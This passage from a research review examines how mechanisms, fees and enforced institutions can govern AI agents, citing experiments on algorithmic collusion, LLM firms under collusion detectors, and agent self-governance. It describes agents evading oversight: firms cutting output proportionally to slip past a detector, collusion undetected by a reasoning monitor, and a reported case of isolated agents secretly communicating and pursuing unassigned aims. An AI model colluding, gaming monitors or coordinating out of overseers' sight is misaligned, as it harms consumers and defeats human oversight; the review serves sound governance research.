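Abada and Lambin, in *Algorithms in Power Markets*, had less success with a different kind of governor, an extra player added to the market to maximise welfare. In their simulation, a few companies each operate home batteries for many households, and the companies' Q-learning algorithms learned to behave as if they were colluding. The added player did little to discipline the companies, and Brero and colleagues report that it left welfare lower than under collusion. Zhang (2023), in *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, tried a welfare-maximising player in the same model and in a simpler one, and it again brought no useful improvement.

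This regulator had a sensible aim but could not set rules. It took part in the market like everyone else and never committed to anything the companies could learn to respond to. The missing commitment may not be the only reason for its poor results, because Brero and colleagues' platform also had a much stronger tool, the power to hide a seller. Their own comparison is better evidence that commitment matters, because the same platform in the same market did worse when it learned alongside the sellers.

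Other interventions did work in the battery market. The published version of Abada and Lambin's study, *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a regulator may succeed by intervening while the algorithms learn, or by requiring them to learn separately. Zhang found taxes and a scheme of rewards and punishments promising. The published study by Abada and Lambin also suggests that the apparent collusion could come from algorithms exploring too little rather than from their sophistication. If so, a rule that works on these algorithms may have been tested on a different problem from the one more capable sellers would cause.

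### When sellers' costs change

Brero and colleagues tested their finished rules on sellers whose costs had risen from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67. A platform with a fixed price threshold of 1.24 hides any seller who charges more, and sellers with these costs would lose money at that price, so consumer surplus was zero.

They had more success with a threshold that depends on both sellers' current prices. In the scoring phase of training, they also replaced the sellers' prices with random ones 40 per cent of the time, so that the platform would learn to handle prices it would not otherwise see. The resulting rule worked much better at the higher costs and still reduced collusion considerably at the original cost. The same training did not help the fixed threshold, because no single level suits both the original cost and the higher ones.

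But a platform that sees only prices cannot tell a seller with high costs from one with low costs that charges the same price. Suppose it shows both sellers to buyers when they charge 1.53, the next price up, because their costs might have risen. If their costs are still 1, the study's demand formula gives each a profit of 0.24 per period at this price, compared with 0.12 when both charge 1.24. If only one seller cut its price to 1.24, it would earn 0.17, so neither has a reason to cut. Consumer surplus falls from 0.94 to 0.67 without any collusion. The platform therefore has to give up some protection against high prices to avoid shutting down the market when costs rise.

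The expanded version of *Stackelberg POMDP*, from October 2026, deals with costs that the platform cannot see. Its learned display rules raised average consumer surplus by 8.4 per cent over the best fixed price cap. This figure probably shows what such rules can add better than the larger gains in the earlier study, where a fixed threshold was already enough.

Brero and colleagues also describe their rules as robust to sellers that behave differently, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their experiment, sellers restarted their exploration at random moments during training, and the evaluation runs used the original seller behaviour. The experiment shows that the platform can learn from disorderly data, but it did not test how the finished rule would work on a new kind of seller.

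Even the original sellers had not finished learning when the researchers scored the platform. After 50,000 periods they still chose prices at random about 60 per cent of the time, so the researchers switched this off for scoring. More learning would change little under a fixed threshold that leaves only one profitable price, but sellers with more time might find a better response to a threshold that depends on prices.

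### Inferring what agents are like

A governor that could infer each agent's costs or skills could set different rules for different agents. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a governor to infer such hidden traits from behaviour. One network estimates the traits that best explain a complete run. A second learns to make the same estimate from the run so far, so that the governor can use it during the run. The governor also trains on runs simulated by its own model, so it needs fewer real ones.

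The researchers tested the method on placing public facilities, organising teams and setting taxes in the AI Economist's world of wood, stone and houses. In the tax test, output was about the same as under a standard method that had no model of the agents, and equality was clearly higher. In the largest test, with 32 agents and five facilities, the method scored 6.62, compared with 6.43 to 6.57 for three standard methods, but its lead over the best of them was smaller than the variation between runs. It reached a score of 6.43 in about 9 per cent fewer training steps than that best standard method.

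These tests use new combinations of the kinds of agents seen in training. In the 32-agent test, every agent has one of two traits, drawn at the start of each run and fixed until the end. A governor that assumes fixed traits could make mistakes if an operator replaced the model behind an agent halfway through. Such a governor also gives capable agents a reason to appear less capable, as in the ratchet effect.

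### One network for many games

In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) trained networks to design incentives for games that were not in their training data. In one task, two agents each choose among 2 to 16 actions. The governor sees only the outcome, such as whether a job got done, and promises each agent a payment for each possible outcome. The network sets these payments from a description of the game. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium the agents will reach. The first network learns from how small changes in the payments would change that prediction.

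On new, randomly generated games, the contracts raised the governor's average payoff by 0.25 by the second network's estimate. When Thoma and colleagues calculated the equilibrium with an exact solver, the gain was 0.05, and the share of contracts that left the governor worse off rose from 21 to 48 per cent. In a second task, the governor taxed agents' choice of machine to make all the jobs finish sooner. The average reduction in finishing time shrank from 0.34 to 0.10. With a looser definition of equilibrium, the contracts kept more of their gain, 0.20 out of 0.33.

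The two evaluations used the same agents and differed only in that the solver calculated their behaviour accurately, while the network approximated it. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network had learned to exploit the second one's errors, and propose retraining the second on the games that the first produces. A tax planner has the same problem when it selects schedules that its simulation overrates. A local search that started from the network's contracts and used the exact solver found better contracts nearby, raising the gain from 0.05 to 0.29.

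### Preparing for the worst response

Instead of trying to predict agents precisely, a governor can choose a rule that works tolerably well under many possible responses. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, score each rule λ by the worst behaviour x that agents might reasonably settle on:

max over λ of [min over x in X(λ) of W(λ, x)].

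X(λ) contains all the patterns of behaviour in which no agent could gain more than ε by switching to a single fixed action. Suppose one rule gives the governor 10 if agents settle on one pattern and 2 if they settle on another, while a second rule gives 7 or 6. Ordinary training might happen to produce the first pattern and select the first rule, but this method selects the second rule.

Finding the worst response is intractable in general, but Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be approximated efficiently in a broad class of games. In the AI Economist's simulated economy, tax policies trained against this approximation improved welfare by up to 15 per cent, even with imperfectly rational taxpayers not seen in training.

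A larger ε protects the governor against agents that make bigger mistakes or have somewhat different aims, but it is much less useful against agents that plan ahead. For these, Zhao and colleagues set ε to at least the largest payoff divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight an agent puts on the next period relative to this one. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, then ε is at least 10. But no agent can gain more than 1 by switching, so X(λ) includes every possible behaviour and the governor has to prepare for all of them.

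### Agents retrained against the rule

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers state which changes they tested and claim robustness only to those. By that standard, there is some evidence on how learned rules hold up against agents that explore more, use another simple learning method, have higher costs or make mistakes. There is almost none for agents that gain new actions, or that have practised on the finished rule with a stronger learning method than the one used in training.

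Brero and colleagues come closest, because their sellers learn from scratch under each rule. But the sellers are of the same simple kind throughout, each seeking its own profit and choosing from five prices. Two sellers with a common operator would maximise their joint profit, and real sellers can also change their products, open second accounts or move to another platform. The tests also did not include language models, which can learn to keep prices high together too.

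MERMAIDE's agents pursue their rewards without considering how their choices will affect later payments, and Banerjee and colleagues leave agents that adapt adversarially to future work. Such an agent could exploit the governor's ability to adjust after a single practice run, which helps it with honest newcomers. If the agent refused a* in practice, the governor might conclude that the agent needed larger payments and offer them in the run that counts.

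A more demanding test would fix the rule, give many new agents a wider choice of actions, train them by different methods to profit from the rule, and report the worst result for the governor. This takes little computing time for simple agents. Brero and colleagues ran 50 million steps of training in 18 hours on one processor core, or roughly a minute for each pair of sellers that learned from scratch. At that speed, a platform could test a finished rule on a thousand differently trained pairs in less than a day. Language-model sellers would take far longer to train, but once the rule was in force, their operators could run the same search for ways to profit from it.

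## Do monitored and enforced rules work better than incentives alone?

Some researchers want to govern AI agents with institutions: public rules, monitoring, sanctions that grow with repeated violations, and a procedure for revising the rules. In experiments with language models, enforced rules have reduced unwanted behaviour much more than written prohibitions. None of these experiments compares a full institution with a plain tax or fee on the same behaviour. Institutions can fail in the same way as taxes, because sanctions are also incentives and agents can adapt to whatever triggers them.

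### A market with three kinds of governance

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two language models each run a firm that makes two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the rival firm has the opposite costs. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that language models in such a market soon divide it between them, each concentrating on the product it makes at lower cost.

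In the first condition, the firms' only instruction was to maximise long-run profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced public rules. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times, for 90 runs per condition.

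The public rules form a graph of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A detector checks for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms producing nearly equal amounts for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A firm that sets off the detector first receives a warning. If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension, which stops the firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. After two clean rounds, a firm earns a credit that lowers the fine. The enforcement program can take only the steps listed in the rules, and it logs each one.

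The researchers measured collusion by comparing each run with the equilibrium that two competing firms would reach. If the price of a product is 100 − Q/2, as in Lin and colleagues' study, where Q is total output, each firm in equilibrium makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. The experiment uses two measures:

- Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their average. It is 0.27 in equilibrium and 1 if the firm makes only one product.
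- Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. It is 0.54 in equilibrium and 1 if one firm makes everything.

A run is in tier 0 if neither specialisation nor concentration is above its equilibrium value. It is in tier 4, "severe", if specialisation is more than 150 per cent above equilibrium, if concentration is more than 80 per cent above, or if specialisation is more than 100 per cent above and concentration is also more than 50 per cent above.

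| Collusion tier | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had mixed effects: the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the sanctions did not work merely as a threat. In round 25, one firm run by GPT-5 Mini still faced a penalty of its entire profit and had no clean rounds on its record.

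### Did the firms compete, or only diversify?

The firms had little opportunity to adapt to the detector. Their weights stayed fixed, they could not talk to each other, and they decided only how much of each product to make. They learned from their own notes and a record of the last 30 rounds. The first sanction in the new experiment took effect around round 5 on average. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin and colleagues' did, a firm had about 45 rounds left to look for a loophole. By comparison, the workers in *LLM Economist* kept improving their response to a new tax for around 120 steps.

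The firms also had a simple way to comply. Their prompts included a notice that listed their current status and the categories being monitored, and gave advice on recovery that began "Diversify across commodities". The detector and the collusion tiers both measure specialisation and concentration, so a firm that followed the advice would avoid fines and lower its tier, whether or not customers benefited. The experiment had no condition with the same notices but no fines, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

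Firms could overcharge without triggering the detector. Suppose both firms gradually cut their output of each product by 18 per cent, to 38.2 and 21.8 units. The price rises from 63.3 to 70, the price a monopolist with the lower cost would charge, and each firm's profit rises from 1,444 to 1,582 per round. The run would still be in tier 0, because specialisation and concentration depend only on the proportions of output, which don't change. The relative difference between the firms' outputs also stays the same, and small cuts made in turn would not look like a simultaneous move. The written prohibition covered this behaviour under "output restriction", but the detector had no signal for it.

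Market outcomes can also suggest collusion where there is none. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion, even though the resulting price of 57.5 is lower than in the competitive equilibrium. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes testing for the enforcement that holds a cartel together instead of inferring collusion from market outcomes. The distinction matters here because each firm has an innocent reason to specialise in the product it makes more cheaply.

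Reading agents' reasoning may not reveal whether they are colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments with a small DeepSeek model in a market where firms set prices. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less collusive. Its profits ranged from almost exactly the competitive level to 78 per cent of the way to the monopoly level, but another language model that read its reasoning rated collusion about equally likely across that range.

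Profit can also be a misleading measure, because it can fall even as customers pay more. When the researchers told the DeepSeek firms to avoid collusion, the firms' profit above the competitive level fell by more than half, but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so the failure of written prohibitions may partly reflect the models tested.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information, and the entry and exit of competitors. They recommend tests with more firms, direct communication, and a deliberate search for loopholes.

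### How large does a sanction have to be?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the market above, two firms that divide the products perfectly earn 1,800 each per round, or 356 more than if they compete. If the sanction is a single fine of 35 per cent, it costs 630, and the chance of paying it has to be at least 56 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent, a chance of 20 per cent is enough.

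This may explain why fines had little effect in the DeepSeek experiments. Another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and set the fines, which were generally a few per cent of profit. The firms' average gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, and the difference was well within the margin of error. In the Cournot market, a fine of 3 per cent would cost a colluding firm 54 per round, so the firm would profit from colluding even if the warden caught it every time.

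The form of the sanction matters as well as its size. If a firm is certain to lose 75 per cent of its profit this round, the output that earns the most before the fine also earns the most after it. The fine changes the firm's behaviour only by giving it a reason to avoid future fines, which it can do by producing whatever the detector accepts. The detector's mistakes therefore matter more when the fine on profit is large.

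A penalty that depends on the harm avoids some of this. Suppose colluding firms earn π(P) at price P. With a fixed fine F and a probability p of paying it, they maximise

π(P) − pF.

The fine may persuade them not to collude at all, but if they do collude, it has no effect on the price they choose. If they must instead pay m times what they overcharged customers, they maximise

π(P) − p × m × (P − P*) × Q,

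where P* is the competitive price. A smaller overcharge now brings a smaller penalty, so they have a reason to lower the price even if they continue to collude.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty of this kind, based on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, on DeepSeek-V3.1. Each market ran for 300 periods. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level, while expected damages brought them close to it. The strongest intervention was adding a competitor that set its prices at random, which pushed the original firms' prices below the competitive benchmark for such a market. Damages are a charge on overpricing, so this result suggests that a well-chosen incentive can achieve much of what an institution does. But a real governor would have to estimate the competitive price, which requires knowing demand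 and costs.

### Agents that vote on their own laws

Agents may notice a problem before an outside governor does, so another option is to let them write the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents govern a shared fishery for 12 rounds. The fish they leave in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short.

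The agents propose laws as short computer programs, which can cap catches, move resources between agents or remove a member. Software checks each proposal and shows its immediate effects before the agents vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents amend or repeal it. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, in three versions of the lake. The table shows how often the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

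| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | Catch five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is nine more successful runs out of 40, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The scarcest lake can supply 28 fish, exactly what four agents need, so removing one member early enough could save the others. Across the three lakes, 17 per cent of the agents' proposed laws would have removed a named agent at once, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed.

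In the scarcest lake, agents with extended reasoning passed many more laws, and the success rate rose to 27.5 per cent. All of these successes involved removing members. A treasury that started with 100 units produced the same rate, but in ten of its eleven successful runs all five agents survived, because they voted to share the money. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15 per cent.

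Votes also depended heavily on how a law presented its effects. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when its removal clause would take effect. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most understood it. Agents could therefore learn to manipulate the procedure for revising rules too, for example by writing a law with a delayed condition that removes a rival.

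### Rules written for different conditions

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules found by an automated search. In one of its three environments, six agents receive 10 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the agents. When m is 1.5, the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but an agent gets back only 0.25 tokens for each token it contributes. Every ten rounds, the agent with the least wealth is eliminated.

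Deliberating groups started without rules and could propose and vote on amendments every ten rounds. The search tested and modified sets of rules over 30 iterations with m at 1.5. It produced three instructions: contribute 10 tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who contributes less, and announce the intention to contribute. Niranjani and colleagues then used these rules unchanged at lower values of m. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

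| Value of m | No rules | Rules from deliberation | Rules from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When m is 0.75, contributing destroys value, and the searched rules go from best to worst. Their score stays flat only because wealth is measured relative to what full contribution would produce at the same m. Full contribution gives each agent 15 tokens per round when m is 1.5 but 7.5 when m is 0.75, which is less than the 10 each agent would have if no one contributed.

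The apparent advantage of rules that can change was not tested under changing conditions, because m stayed constant within each run. The deliberating groups wrote new rules for the conditions they were in and never had to notice that an old rule had stopped working. Agents without any rules also adjusted, and by 0.75 they trailed the deliberating groups by only 0.023. The researchers also did not repeat the search at the lower values of m, which might have produced better rules.

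In 29 of the 30 deliberation runs across the three environments, the group adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The groups assumed that some authority would apply these penalties, but the simulation had none. No group adopted a rule that asked members to punish one another at their own expense. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their members, but nearly all of these groups were willing to write sanctions, even though they provided no way to carry them out. In Rehm's fishery, where laws executed automatically, agents passed 35 per cent of proposed catch limits.

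Much of the searched rules' advantage has been attributed to punishment, yet no agent in the token game ever paid to punish another. The threat may have been enough, or the agents may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. They kept contributing even when doing so made the whole group poorer. The Cournot firms, by contrast, largely ignored a written prohibition. An exact command may be easier for a model to follow than a general ban, although the experiments also used different models.

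### Can revision keep up with adaptation?

The Lucas critique applies to any single version of an institution, including its detector's thresholds, fines and notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues refined their thresholds and selected fines in pilot runs, then held both constant while collecting new data. The new data show that the result can be repeated with the same kinds of agents, but they cannot show how firms would behave after a long search for ways around those thresholds.

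Institutions can still work if the governor revises the rules as agents adapt. For example, if firms start to cut output in proportion, the governor can add a signal for high prices. The success of this approach depends on how often the governor revises the rules and how quickly agents find loopholes. Suppose the governor revises the rules every 50 rounds and agents need 5 rounds to find a new loophole. The rules then work as intended only 10 per cent of the time. If agents need 40 rounds, the rules work 80 per cent of the time. Revisions can also steadily improve the rules if there are few profitable loopholes and closing one doesn't open another.

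The governor must also be able to tell when its detector is missing a problem. In the example of proportional cuts, the detector would open no cases, so its log would look like that of a competitive market. The governor would need a measure that it doesn't use to decide sanctions, such as prices or customer complaints. If it later bases fines on that measure too, firms will have a reason to manipulate it, and the governor will need another independent check.

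Agents that expect the rules to be revised may also try to influence the revision, as in the ratchet effect. If the agents vote on revisions, they may reject the most effective sanctions. An outside governor avoids that conflict of interest but may know less about what the agents are doing.

A new model can also disrupt an institution even when no agent tries to evade the rules. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised groups of agents according to seven historical systems of government and measured how well they completed office tasks. A system based on China's Tang dynasty, in which a reviewer can send plans back for revision, scored 88.2 per cent with MiniMax M2.5 and 27.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps. The choice of system mattered much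 less on a set of harder tasks. The study measured performance, not rule-breaking, but it suggests that a governor should retest its procedures whenever operators change their models. Fei and colleagues propose systems that reorganise themselves as conditions change, but they tested only fixed ones.

An institution that monitors and enforces rules can collect better evidence for revising them than a governor that only resets a fee. The Cournot program's log links every sanction to its evidence and to the version of the rules in force. If firms' behaviour shifted after a governor changed one threshold, the governor could check which cases had disappeared and look for what replaced them. It could also replay the market with copies of the same agents under the old and new thresholds, although agents that recognise a test may behave differently in it.

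## Can a governing body aim at outcomes of the whole population?

Governors often care about outcomes of a whole population, such as total welfare, equality or competition in a market. They can pursue these only indirectly, by changing what each agent stands to gain. Even a governor that knew exactly how each agent would respond to a rule when acting alone could miss its target, because agents also respond to one another. It could try to steer the population by watching its overall response, limit itself to a few simple rules, or repeatedly test and revise rules on copies of the agents.

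### Many outcomes from the same agents

A rule can affect agents it does not apply to. In the AI Economist, for example, a tax on rich builders cut the incomes of poorer gatherers. A single rule can lead to more than one equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

In the 1970s, economists showed that one can infer little about a market from the fact that everyone in it is rational. Suppose people start with some goods and trade them. The *excess demand* for a good is the amount people want at current prices minus the amount that exists. A good's price rises if its excess demand is positive and falls if it is negative, and the market is in equilibrium when excess demand is zero for every good. By Walras' law, the values of all the excess demands must add up to zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

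*Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) showed that over some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial, even though every individual maximises utility. At any one set of prices, Walras' law is the only restriction on how much people demand and how their demand changes with price. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended this to almost any continuous pattern of price movements, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods (Ackerman, 1999, *Still Dead After All These Years*). The result is known as the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem.

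For example, the excess demand for computing time could be

z(p) = −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3).

The market is in equilibrium at prices of 1, 2 and 3. If the price is slightly above 2, demand exceeds supply and the price keeps rising, so only 1 and 3 are stable. Suppose the price is 1, and a governor tries to raise it a little by buying computing time with its own reserves.

| Amount the governor buys | Price |
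|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.21 |
| 0.4 | 3.16 |
| 0 again | 3.00 |

The governor cannot predict the jump at the fourth purchase from the first three. When the governor stops buying, the price stays at 3, though nobody's preferences have changed. The governor would have to sell about 0.39 units to bring the price back down. Both stable equilibria are efficient in the economist's sense that no one can gain without someone else losing, but sellers of computing time do much better in one and buyers in the other.

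Ackerman applies this to a common argument about redistribution. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that, in an idealised economy, any efficient outcome is an equilibrium for some initial distribution of wealth. Economists often conclude that a government can reach the efficient outcome it wants by redistributing wealth and then leaving the market alone. But the market could settle at a different equilibrium, or never settle at all.

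A population of nearly identical AI agents may be no easier to predict than a varied one. Ackerman reports a 1986 proof by Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch that the full range of behaviour is possible even if all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income. Some economists have hoped that variety in people's tastes would make total demand better behaved. If they are right, a market full of copies of one model could be less stable than a human one.

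The theorem shows that markets can behave this way, not that real ones often do. A governor can't predict the total from knowing only that each agent is rational, though it can rule out many outcomes if it knows the agents' actual preferences.

### Steering by the overall response

A governor could instead measure what the population does and adjust its payments accordingly. Widmer, Huang and He (2025) prove in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* that this can work in *mean-field games*. In these games, agents are so numerous and alike that each is affected only by the overall distribution of what the others do.

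The agents play the same game over many rounds. At each step of a round, an agent is in some state, such as a place on a map, and chooses an action. The governor's measure of success depends on what share of agents is in each state and takes each action. After each round, the governor sees these shares, the path of one randomly chosen agent, and a noisy record of that agent's rewards. At the start, it doesn't know where actions lead or what rewards the agents receive.

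Suppose the governor wants 60 per cent of the agents at a junction to turn left and 40 per cent to turn right, but 70 per cent are turning left. It pays less for an action as that action's share rises above the target, and it adds the same amount to both payments so that neither is negative. By the study's formula, it pays 0.04 for turning left and 0.24 for turning right. If the share turning left falls to 65 per cent, the payments halve, and at 60 per cent they are zero. The governor only has to count how many agents turn each way, and does not need to know where the roads lead.

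The governor does need to know what the agents' actions lead to in order to choose a good target. It considers every model of their effects that is consistent with its data, finds the strategy that would score best under the most favourable of these models, and steers the agents towards it. If the strategy works less well than expected, the governor learns something about what the actions lead to. It changes its target only when it has doubled its observations of some action, which gives the agents time to adapt.

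The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Agents have low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds, so an agent cannot use early gains to make up for ignoring a later change in payments.
- A small change in the population's behaviour makes only a small difference to the governor's measure of success.
- The governor has a set of possible descriptions of the agents' rewards, and one of them is correct.

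The benchmark is the best outcome the agents could produce if they all followed the same strategy. For agents that use a standard learning method, the total shortfall from this benchmark over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). This is the same slow rate at which the average payment shrinks when steering a small group of agents.

If agents care only about the payments, the average cost also shrinks to zero. If they have interests of their own, the governor has to keep paying to offset them. Suppose turning left is worth 0.8 to an agent, turning right 0.5, and no action can be worth more than 1. The study's baseline raises the value of both actions to 1, which costs 0.32 per agent per round when 60 per cent turn left. Paying 0.3 only to agents who turn right would also make the two actions equally attractive, and would cost 0.12.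 Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper methods may exist.

This is the strongest argument for aiming at outcomes of a whole population, because the target need not be an equilibrium of the original game and the governor can learn what it needs as it goes. But the proof requires that other agents' actions not affect how an agent's state changes, although they may affect its rewards. A market breaks this condition, since what an agent owns tomorrow depends on today's prices, which depend on everyone's trades. So the guarantee does not cover the market for computing time.

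Each agent must also be too small to affect the overall outcome on its own. An operator that ran 70 per cent of the agents at the junction could send them all left in every round and receive at least 0.04 for each, whereas it would receive nothing at the target.

### The case for simple rules

Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments should rely on general rules instead of planning economic outcomes with machine learning. The rules are that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, exchange is voluntary, and people must keep their agreements.

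One obstacle to planning is a lack of data. By a common rule of thumb, training a complex neural network takes about 10 million labelled observations. The United States had 292 quarters of reliable national output data from 1947 to 2019, and economists often discard the earlier quarters because the economy has changed so much since then.

The Lucas critique is another obstacle. Fernández-Villaverde used to fly between Philadelphia and Boston. He bought a business-class ticket if it was cheap enough and otherwise hoped for a free upgrade. American Airlines then tightened its upgrade rules, which hurt travellers who took many cheap flights. He took a few expensive ones, so he now had less competition for upgrades and became less willing to pay for business class. Data from before the change could not show how far his willingness to pay would fall.

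Experiments help, but they can miss effects on the whole population. A coffee shop can move its soda stand and measure the change in sales. If a government made every shop move its stand, soda prices and people's diets would change too, and a trial in one shop would not show those changes.

The last obstacle, which Fernández-Villaverde considers the most serious, is that the necessary knowledge is spread among many people who have little reason to share it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Statistics leave out such details because they group together things that differ in location or quality. Prices can coordinate people without collecting this knowledge in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though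 hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

More computing power would not solve the problem. In a department with about 32 teachers, finding the best timetable from their stated preferences takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't mind teaching a large new course has no reason to admit it, since the extra work brings no extra pay. If the department asked professors to name a price for each course, they would ask for more whenever they thought their colleagues disliked that course. Newly hired professors could even start acting in ways that disguise which courses they are willing to teach.

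The argument has clear strengths when applied to AI agents. A general rule does not depend on an estimate of anyone's behaviour, so it does not become outdated when agents learn. It is also easier to commit to than a schedule that needs constant adjustment.

The data obstacle is weaker for AI agents, because a governor with copies of them can generate its own observations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) also challenge the argument about dispersed knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they argue that powerful AI can record local knowledge that people previously could not pass on, and can process far more of it in one place. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

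But even if an AI agent's logs record the knowledge a governor needs, its operator may prefer to hide or alter them. A firm can demand the logs of agents it owns, so better AI helps the head of a firm more than it helps a governor dealing with independent operators.

Simple rules also do not determine which equilibrium a population reaches. Even if everyone in the market for computing time respected property, traded voluntarily and kept every agreement, the price could be either 1 or 3. Fernández-Villaverde argues that centuries of trial and error led the law to good rules, much as reinforcement learning finds good strategies. But that process took place among people. A rule that gives a resource to whoever claims it first may work when claiming takes effort, and much less well when one operator's software can claim thousands of items in a second.

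### Rules for agents that form their own conventions

Agents can also develop practices that no rule provides for. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, coordinated their work and pursued shared aims beyond their assigned tasks. A governor that considered only each agent's incentives would have had trouble foreseeing this.

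Törnberg proposes seven principles for designing institutions, drawn from research on how people manage shared resources, run organisations and produce reliable knowledge. The table applies them to research by AI agents and adds a risk for each. Törnberg names most of these risks.

| Principle | Example in research | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit also contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews or collusion |
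| Authority is accountable | Editors qualify by their record, and authors can appeal | Editors conform in order to score well |
| Different functions are separate | One process checks whether a finding is sound, another whether it is important | Poorer coordination |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and record their views before seeing others' | Seemingly different agents share a model and its errors |
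| Errors can be corrected | Agents earn rewards for replications and criticism | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals and agents choose methods | Agents pursue only what is measured |
| Rules are open to revision | Researchers compare rules in experiments | Informal habits undermine the formal rules |

Törnberg doesn't assume that principles from human institutions will work for AI. For example, reputation matters less to an agent that its operator can copy or replace, so the operator has to be accountable. Törnberg mainly proposes giving matched populations of agents the same tasks and resources under different rules, then comparing the results. This partly answers the soda-stand objection, because a governor can apply a rule to an entire simulated population but could hardly do so with a country.

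Törnberg has built an experimental journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that follows five of the principles, but reports no results from it. An experiment can show that one set of rules produces more discoveries and another makes agents respect their limits better, but people still have to choose the target by deciding how much each of these outcomes matters.

### The same traders under five market rules

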